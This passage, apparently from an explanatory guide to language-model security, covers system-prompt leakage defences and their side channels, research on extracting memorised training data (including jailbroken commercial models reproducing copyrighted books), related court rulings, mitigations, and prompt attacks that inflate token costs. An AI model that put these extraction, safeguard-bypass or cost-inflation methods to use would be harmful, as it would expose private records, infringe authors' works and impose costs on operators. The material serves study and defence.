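*M* = (1 ÷ *n*) × [log P(*r*₁ | *p*, *q*) + … + log P(*r*ₙ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁)].

A reply that copies the prompt should usually be easier to predict from it than an unrelated reply. Before using the system, the operator collects scores for replies that leak the prompt and for replies generated without it, and fits a bell curve to each set. PromptKeeper then compares how well the new score fits the two curves:

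likelihood ratio = density under the "leak" curve ÷ density under the "no leak" curve.

If the ratio is below a threshold, the user gets the original reply. Otherwise, the model generates a new reply using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of leaking replies should pass. Letting more leaking replies pass would reduce false alarms.

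The test used prompts from 79 GPT Store applications and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words in the model's replies to extraction queries matched the true prompt.

| Defence | Average overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 55.6 | 97.6 |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 48.8 | 92.2 |
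| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 70.9 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 30.3 |

On average, PromptKeeper did almost as well as removing the prompt, but the highest score shows that substantial leaks could still occur. PromptKeeper also needs the full prompt and detailed token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. If the prompt changes with each request, the operator has to fit new curves every time.

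Yang and colleagues later found a larger drop in usefulness. They tested PromptKeeper on ordinary questions with three small models and rated how useful the replies were from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 4.0 to 5.6, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for defences that only changed the prompt's wording. The researchers attribute the drop to false alarms, because ordinary replies vary more in predictability than PromptKeeper allows for. A false alarm can also remove rules the operator needs. If Larkspur's dummy prompt omits the ban on quoting flight prices, the new reply may quote one.

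Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which adds trained numerical values after the secrecy instruction to keep the model's attention on that instruction. They report that it protects about as well as the strongest existing defences, with over 33% better usability, but an operator needs access to the model's internals to use it.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Blocking a reply can reveal the information it was meant to protect. Jiang and colleagues gave an email assistant a hidden limit of 100 words and modified PromptKeeper to return nothing, instead of regenerating the reply, when it detected a leak. They then asked the model to repeat sentences containing different guesses at the limit. It repeated guesses far from 100, but the reply was blank when the guess was close, so an attacker could find the approximate limit by noting which replies were blank. When PromptKeeper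 regenerated replies as usual, the model repeated the guesses whether they were right or wrong.

This kind of search works best when there are few possible answers. Trying every whole number from 20 to 200 takes 181 guesses. A random 16-character code of upper- and lower-case letters and digits has 62¹⁶ (about 4.8 × 10²⁸) possibilities, so guessing is infeasible if the filter reacts only to the complete code. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that most defences examine individual inputs or outputs, which makes a coordinated series of queries harder to catch.

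Regenerating a reply can also leave clues, because it takes extra time and the dummy prompt may change the chatbot's style. If Larkspur's chatbot always answers in three sentences but produces ten after a delay, an attacker may guess that their last question came close to something hidden.

Customers can also discover a refund limit enforced in ordinary code, for example by seeing the tool accept $200 and reject $201. But knowing the limit doesn't help them exceed it.

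## How can a model be made to reproduce its training data?

A model can reproduce memorised training text even when its context window contains only the attacker's message, because the text is stored in the model's weights rather than in the window, where a system prompt sits. This memorisation is unintentional, and even the developer has no complete list of what a model has memorised.

### Why training stores some text exactly

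During training, software runs through a passage token by token and adjusts the weights to make each real next token more probable. For a passage with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it tries to reduce the loss:

loss = −[log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)].

The loss on a passage reaches zero when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1, and the model would then reproduce the passage exactly. For most text, the loss stays far above zero even after training, because the same weights also have to predict a vast number of other passages.

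A model can predict much of an ordinary sentence from general patterns such as grammar and common facts. These patterns are little help with the last four digits in "for repairs, call Oakfield Clocks on 555-0142", because nothing about English predicts them. The model can learn to predict them only if its weights come to encode the number in some form. Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that the weights hold statistical relationships rather than database entries. For some passages, these relationships are strong enough to regenerate the text.

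Training pushes the weights towards the shop's number only a few times if one web page gives it, but hundreds of times if 500 pages do. A larger model also has more capacity to store such details. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which the amount of extractable text rose consistently with both repetition and model size.

Longer prompts also make a model more likely to reproduce its training data, as Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). The words "for repairs, call" could continue in thousands of ways, but a whole paragraph from one shop's website narrows the likely continuation to that shop's number.

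The amount a model memorises varies widely, even among famous works. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, measured how much of 200 books a range of open models had memorised. The amount depended on the model's family, its size and the book, and in extreme cases a model had memorised an entire book.

### What the attacker has to know

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation by what the attacker knows. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model continues it correctly when given its true beginning. The standard test, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gives the model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether its output matches what comes next. A developer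 can run this test on its own data, but an outsider can run it only on documents they partly have, such as a letter with some details blacked out.

A passage is extractably memorised if someone with no access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. This is closer to a real attack than discoverable memorisation is. A passage can be discoverable but not extractable in practice if the only prompt that works is an opening that no outsider would guess.

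A model can also output memorised text when the user isn't trying to obtain it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call any near-exact copy in a model's output "regurgitation", whatever the user intended, and use "extraction" only for deliberate attempts.

Both of Nasr and colleagues' definitions classify a passage as either memorised or not memorised, but chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so they may reproduce a passage in one reply and not in another. As with system prompts, the probability *q* that a single reply reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 99%, *q* is about 61%. At 90% per token, *q* is about 0.5%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would reproduce the passage every time in both cases. The amount of memorisation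 a tester measures therefore depends on how they generate the text.

An attacker can also keep sampling. As with repeated attacks on an agent, *n* independent samples reproduce the passage at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1%, a test with one sample will miss the passage 99% of the time, but a test with 230 samples has about a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

The same formula shows that some memorised text would take too many attempts to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors studied *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. By their measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book word for word, but only 12.3% was in passages that an attacker would have a 95% chance of extracting within 100,000 attempts. For the least probable memorised passages, *q* was about 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of extracting such a passage would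 require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second.

They therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if a realistic number of queries would produce it. Nasr and colleagues proposed a different test, which concerns what the attacker knows. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) points out that extracting a single 50-token passage may take thousands of runs of the same prompt, so a successful extraction does not mean that a typical user would ever see the text.

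### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave the first large demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated many texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used the probabilities it assigned to each to pick out those it had probably memorised. They recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word, including rare and sensitive ones.

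GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Developers train chatbots to answer questions and refuse some requests, often called alignment training, so a chatbot that receives half a sentence doesn't usually complete it. Standard extraction tests therefore found little memorised text in chatbots, which could have meant that the chatbots had memorised little.

Nasr and colleagues found prompts that made ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, stop behaving like an assistant and output passages from its training data. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a collection of text that OpenAI had probably used in training. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters long.

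A later version of the work appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes related experiments in which his co-author Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further on new examples). The fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles that were not in those examples.

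A prompt cannot add anything to a model's weights, so the passages that Nasr and colleagues recovered must already have been stored in them. Alignment training had made the model less likely to output these passages but had not removed them.

### Books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tested 13 books in August and September 2025, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the results provide little evidence about less famous works.

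In the first phase, the researchers gave a model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. They moved to the next phase only if the reply at least loosely matched the real continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, but the researchers first had to defeat the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue and joined its replies together. They stopped when the model refused or signalled the end of the book, when they reached a query limit, or when the provider's server returned an error. The only text they supplied from the book was the opening passage. The attack falls between discoverable and extractable memorisation because the attacker needs the book's real opening, but anyone can look that up if the book is published.

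The researchers could not simply count every matching phrase, because two texts about the same characters will share many short ones. They used a program that works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches the text on either side in the same way. The matches have to come in the same order in both texts, and each part of the book can count only once.
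2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any result with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, then discards any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left, without counting the gaps.

The final score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks ÷ total words in the book.

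Joining blocks allows for small differences, such as a changed comma, while the 100-word minimum excludes chance matches. For example, GPT-4.1 produced a long scene with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones* but almost none of its wording, and the scene scored close to zero. The measure can miss real extraction because it doesn't count passages that the model reproduces out of order.

The table shows near-verbatim recall, calculated from the word counts that Ahmed and colleagues published. A dash means they report no result for the second phase.

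| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (jailbroken) | GPT-4.1 (jailbroken) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | – | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 3.9% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
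| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | – | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's main text gives slightly higher figures for the first *Harry Potter* book: 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. It lists GPT-4.1's recall of *A Game of Thrones* as exactly zero. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

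Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost in full, two of them in copyright. No other model came close to that with any book except the first *Harry Potter*. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% of that book, but even that is about 3,200 words. The longest single block reproduced from the book was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of its refusals. Its *Harry Potter* run ended when it refused to go past the first chapter. In a more intensive test, the researchers restarted at each chapter by supplying that chapter's first sentence, and recovered more text. The main results are therefore a lower limit on what the model had memorised.

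The table is also not a ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly report the run that recovered the most text.

For the first *Harry Potter* book, the second phase cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $8.16 with Grok 3, $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $1.37 with GPT-4.1, whose run ended early. The researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The low cost matters more for memorised text that nobody can find elsewhere, which might also be cheap to extract.

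### How researchers rule out other sources

Running an open model on a computer with no network connection is the cleanest way to rule out tools and retrieved documents as the source of a text. The model's output then depends only on its weights, the prompt and the random choice of tokens.

Testers of commercial models have less control. They can use the provider's developer interface, supply no documents and leave search tools off, but they cannot inspect the provider's system. Ahmed and colleagues do not report whether web search was off. It probably was, because developers normally have to turn it on. The small errors in the outputs also look more like imperfect memory than copying from a web page. For example, in a passage from *The Catcher in the Rye*, Grok 3 wrote "kick" where the book has "bang". But a model can also make mistakes when it copies, so these errors don't prove that the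 text came from memory.

In an early test through ChatGPT's web application, the group also obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*. This is weaker evidence of memorisation because such applications can search the web, where the book is freely available.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. No model got past the first phase, so it is unlikely that the models could produce a convincing match just by imitating the style of the opening. But a failure does not prove that a book was missing from the training data. All four models also failed the first phase on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from a collection that developers have used for training.

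A model's output can also come from the prompt, since a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors found a less obvious version of this problem in a published test that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, the test worked for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Success with the Gretzky quotation was therefore not evidence that the model had memorised it.

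Their solution is to run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They score each passage by how probable the model finds it, then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unseen passages + 1).

If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, *p* is 1 ÷ 5,001, or about 0.02%. An unseen passage of the same kind would score this high only about once in 5,000 tests, so memorisation is the better explanation.

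They used this approach on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data ended and 5,000 from afterwards. When the model had to supply the next ten tokens, it was right for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it was right for 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which contained text already in the training data. This is why researchers commonly require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

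Text chosen as unseen has to be checked for passages that were in the training data. The group compared *The Hunger Games* with a later book in the same series. The later book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in Llama's training data, so the group had to remove such quotations before making the comparison.

A 50-token minimum doesn't work for telephone numbers, which are much shorter. But if a model gives a named person's ten-digit number on the first attempt, the match is unlikely to be luck, because a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. The evidence is weaker if the attacker makes many attempts or the area code is easy to guess.

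### Text the model almost remembers

A model may have memorised nearly all of a passage but get one token wrong. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, give the example of a training text that reads "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the text up to "456", the model continues with "666". Given one more correct digit, it completes the number. A standard test with the shorter prompt would have found no memorisation.

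Chen and Shokri measure this by counting how many of a passage's last *n* tokens are not the model's first choice, given the correct text before each one. When this count, *k*, is 0, greedy decoding reproduces the ending exactly.

They tested 7,000 passages of seven kinds, including code, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. With endings of ten tokens, *k* was 0 for 10.5% of the passages, 1 for 8.2% and 2 for 10.6%. *k* was 0 for more than 40% of the passages of GitHub code. Larger models had a lower average *k*, which fits the earlier finding that they memorise more.

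Chen and Shokri call every passage with *k* above 0 partially memorised, which covers 89.5% of the total. This is too broad, because a fluent model can guess several of the next ten tokens in text it has never seen. They don't compare these counts with counts for unseen text, so the figures mix memorisation with ordinary prediction.

Their attack tries to separate the two by using a much smaller reference model, which should have memorised less. At each step, it chooses the token with the highest score:

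score = P(token in target model) ÷ [0.75 × P(token in reference model) + 0.25].

Suppose the target model gives "6" a 35% probability of being Alice's next digit and gives the correct digit, "7", a 30% probability. Greedy decoding picks "6". If the reference model gives "6" a 30% probability and "7" only 5%, the scores are about 0.74 for "6" and 1.04 for "7", so the attack picks "7". The target model gives "7" a much higher probability than the reference model does, which suggests that the number was in the target model's training data.

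Across five sizes of Pythia, the attack recovered an average of 4.9% to 9.1% of the passages that greedy decoding gets wrong by one token, and fewer than 1% of those it gets wrong by two. On Pythia-2.8B, the success rate for passages with one wrong token was 6.6% with ten-token endings and 6.0% with 50-token endings, so the result does not depend on short, predictable phrases.

The attack also misses some passages that greedy decoding gets right. On Pythia-6.9B, it recovered only 87.1% of the passages that greedy decoding recovered. Going by the published averages, an attacker who switched from greedy decoding to this method would lose about 14 passages in every 1,000 and gain about eight. Using both methods would make more sense, but the attacker would then have to decide which answer is correct when they differ.

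The attack needs the true beginning of a passage, so it tests discoverable memorisation. It also needs the target model's token probabilities and a reference model that splits text into tokens the same way. Some commercial services reveal the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, but Chen and Shokri tested only open models.

### Later tests and disputed results

Ahmed and colleagues tested four models from the first half of 2025. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the results do not show how much text current models would reproduce. The rules on song lyrics in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt suggest that Anthropic still sees some risk, although a model can also get lyrics from a web search.

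In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* much higher recall after fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words. This goes beyond a prompt attack because the attacker changes the model's weights as well as its input.

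Cooper disputes the percentages. Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and counted any run of at least five words that matched any part of the book. For a book of 300 excerpts, that means searching 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. The summaries are also about half as long as the excerpts and follow them sentence by sentence, so they can reveal some of the wording. The researchers removed five-word phrases that the prompt already contained, but shorter hints remain.

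Cooper is a co-author of the competing work by Ahmed and colleagues, but his objection is sound. He says Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on books the models had never seen, so we can't tell how much of the 85–90% is due to chance or leaked wording. He accepts that the passages of several hundred words were extracted from the models' training data. The study by Liu and colleagues is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised text, but not that the models had memorised nearly all of any book.

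In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for access keys, which developers sometimes leave in public code by mistake. Their method trains a local model to imitate a commercial model's answers, then uses the local model to generate and filter possible keys. In controlled tests, the researchers first fine-tuned small models on real keys, so they knew which keys to look for. The tests measure how well the method recovers stored keys, but not how many keys a commercial model has stored.

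Zhao and colleagues also report recovering keys from three deployed systems, with OpenAI's models and Claude Code among the targets. To show that a key came from training data, testers have to match it to a key that really existed, because a model can generate a new string with the right length, characters and opening letters. With a coding agent such as Claude Code, they also have to check that the agent didn't read the key from a file on the computer.

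## Who is harmed by recovered training data, and what prevents recovery?

Recovered training text can harm the people it describes, its authors, or an organisation that fine-tuned a model on its own documents. How much harm extraction adds depends partly on whether the attacker could find the text elsewhere.

### Three kinds of victim

Extracting a person's telephone number from a model does more harm once the web page that listed it has gone, because while the page is public a search engine will usually find the number faster. The person can ask the website to delete the number and the search engine to drop the link, but neither step changes a model that has already memorised it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, took the view in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people querying it are very unlikely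 to obtain that data.

Authors can lose sales or licence fees when a model reproduces their work, even if the work is already public. Few readers will extract a *Harry Potter* novel to avoid buying one, because extraction costs $120, more than the book. A chatbot that supplies song lyrics on request competes more directly with websites that pay to display them.

An organisation's private documents are the most serious case, because every recovered passage is a new disclosure. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a small model on 20,000 patient letters so that it can draft new ones. The clinic's record system lets a receptionist open appointment letters but not psychiatric reports. The model has no such restrictions, because everyone uses the same weights. Fine-tuning also tends to go through a small collection several times, so the model is trained repeatedly on even a unique letter. Anyone who has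 worked at the clinic knows how its letters begin, and those openings make good extraction prompts.

### Measurements from fine-tuned models

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which the publisher of an open model secretly trains it to reveal its later training data in response to a particular instruction. A company then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it as a service, which the publisher can query. Across four models and two datasets, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% in ideal ones. These figures show how much a fine-tuned model can store, but most attackers get no chance to tamper with the model first.

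In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar and colleagues found that adding personal details to the training data increased the memorisation of other people's details by as much as 7.5 times, and that removing some details could cause the model to memorise others. So if a patient asks the clinic to delete her letters and it retrains the model without them, it has to test again whether the model has memorised other patients' letters.

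Neither study shows how often a curious receptionist would succeed. That depends on the model, the number of passes over the data and how much of a letter the receptionist already knows, so the clinic would have to measure it on its own model.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Copyright gives authors control over copying, so a developer's liability can depend on whether a model's weights count as a copy of a memorised work. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this question in November 2025.

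GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in ChatGPT's output both infringed copyright. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court did not apply the EU exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision covered only "a limited set of lyrics". The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December.

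In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns and features, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

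The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had lyrics that the model had produced, whereas Getty argued that something can be an "infringing copy" in UK law even if no copy was made. A model may also memorise one book almost completely and hardly any of another, so a finding about Getty's photographs does not settle whether a language model contains a particular song.

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge called the point "both novel and important", according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026.

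### The Suno ruling

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court extended its reasoning to music in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model turns text prompts into songs. Conventus Law reports that GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs but no melody, and that Suno's model produced recognisable versions of the tunes. The court concluded that the melodies must have come from the model's weights.

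Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim covered only six songs. It also held that a copy need not be exact, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of the recording although it discards some of the sound. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* stresses in its criticism that only numerical parameters remain once a developer has deleted the training data. The MP3 comparison answers part of this criticism, because an MP3 file is also just numbers until a program decodes it.

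GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court reasoned that repetition does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. That is correct for any single attempt, but more attempts make a chance resemblance more likely. Running the same number of prompts for songs released after the model's training would have shown how often chance resemblances occur. The court refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches. Six recognisable melodies are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the test was less rigorous than the best extraction experiments.

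The court held that the text and data mining exception can cover copies made while preparing training data, but not works memorised in the weights. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno can appeal. If higher courts adopt this view, developers will have to prevent memorisation to train on protected works under the exception.

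### Pending questions in the EU and the United States

The EU's highest court has yet to rule on generative AI. In its first such case, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the mining exception generally permits training, according to the press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). But he considers the training questions hypothetical in this case, and in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) he calls some of his views on them provisional.

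His main advice concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web, which reach the answer through the context window rather than the weights. In his view, reusing an article's wording so recognisably that users no longer need the original can infringe the publisher's rights. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent the copying. The opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later.

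American courts have not decided whether a model is itself a copy of what it memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but those cases did not turn on memorised text in the weights. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only when extracting the work is straightforward. They call that result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. (Lemley formerly represented the defendants in both California cases.)

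Under that approach, a developer could reduce its legal risk by making text hard to extract. But under the Munich rulings, keeping a memorised work in the model's weights is itself infringement, so blocking the output would not be enough to avoid liability.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication means deleting repeated passages from the training data, so the model has fewer chances to learn them exactly. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about ten times less often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so the main drawback is the computing needed to find the duplicates.

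Deduplicating the training data stops a model from memorising some text, but it can't guarantee that any particular passage won't be memorised. A model can memorise a passage it saw only once, and a search for exact duplicates will miss copies of a song that differ only in punctuation. Deduplication also does little for the clinic, because its letters are mostly unique. The clinic could reduce repetition by training on the letters fewer times, though the model might then draft worse letters.

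### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. In each training step, the software caps the influence of every record on the weights and then adds random noise. For any outcome, such as an attacker recovering a telephone number, the guarantee is

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ,

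and the same holds with the two cases swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much a record may change the odds. At ε = 0.1 it can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, at ε = 2 about 7.4 times and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it had trained from the start with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose an attacker who knew nothing about a ten-digit number would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. If the number was in one VaultGemma training record, the attacker's chance is at most

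7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 1.2 billion. Google also found no detectable memorisation in the standard test with 50-token prompts.

The guarantee covers a record rather than a person, and a record for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the same number appears in five sequences, the multiplier grows from e² to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The clinic would therefore need to treat all of one patient's letters as a single record.

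Differential privacy is the only one of these measures with a mathematical guarantee, but it makes training take more computation, and the noise it adds makes the model less accurate, especially on rare details. Google reported that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. These drawbacks can be easier to accept in fine-tuning, where the base model has already learned general language from public text and only the private records need protection.

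### Filters that block exact matches

An output filter compares each reply with an index of the training text and blocks long matches. This makes memorized text harder to extract but doesn't remove it from the weights. The filter protects only a service that the developer controls, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

Suppose the clinic blocks any reply that shares eight consecutive words with a patient letter. One letter contains this invented sentence:

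*Patient 4471, Ruth Ellery, was prescribed lithium on 3 March after a second admission.*

The model produces:

*Ruth Ellery, patient 4471, was put on lithium on 3 March after her second admission.*

The two sentences share at most five consecutive words, "lithium on 3 March after", so the reply passes even though it reveals everything in the original. A five-word limit would catch this sentence, but it would also block many harmless replies that contain common phrases.

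Models can make such changes without being asked to, as Grok 3 did when it replaced a word in *The Catcher in the Rye*. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that prevented every exact match with the training data, but the model still leaked close copies. A filter is more useful against accidental reproduction of long passages, such as a page of a novel. But its index can itself be sensitive, since the clinic would have to keep its patient letters searchable for as long as the model was in use.

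### Unlearning

The certain way to remove a document's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is extremely expensive for a large commercial model. It is easier for the clinic, which can delete the fine-tuned model, return to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning without the letter. This removes the information only if no other letter contains it.

Unlearning methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. They can make the model worse at related tasks, and they may hide the text without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve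 their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid it.

Testing an unlearned model only by prompting it for the deleted text could therefore miss most of what remains. This matters most for downloadable models, because users of a hosted service cannot change how the provider stores the weights.

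The clinic may not need to train the model on the letters. It could keep them in its record system and have the software retrieve only those the current user is allowed to open. A prompt attack could still expose a retrieved letter, but the software would never retrieve a psychiatric report for the receptionist, and the clinic could delete a letter without retraining the model.

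## How can a prompt waste tokens, and who pays?

A prompt attack can cost its victim money even if it reveals no data and triggers no harmful tool call. The attacker supplies a short text, and the victim pays for the thousands of tokens a model generates in response.

### The price of one request

Providers that charge by the token usually set one price for input and a higher one for output, and they bill reasoning tokens as output:

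cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens).

Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens, 400 reasoning tokens and 100 answer tokens costs 0.4 cents for the input and 0.5 cents for the output, or 0.9 cents in total. If an attack makes the model produce 46 times as much reasoning (18,400 tokens), the total rises to 18.9 cents. The total is only 21 times higher because the input and the answer cost the same as before. The user sees the same 100-token answer in both cases.

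Who pays depends on how the service charges and on who wrote the attack. An attacker with a pay-per-token account would pay for their own attack, so they have little to gain. The operator pays if it's a shop offering a free chatbot or a provider selling a flat monthly subscription. At the prices above, about 106 of the inflated requests would use up a $20 subscription fee. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker can plant one text on a web page, and the cost falls on whoever pays for each agent that reads it.

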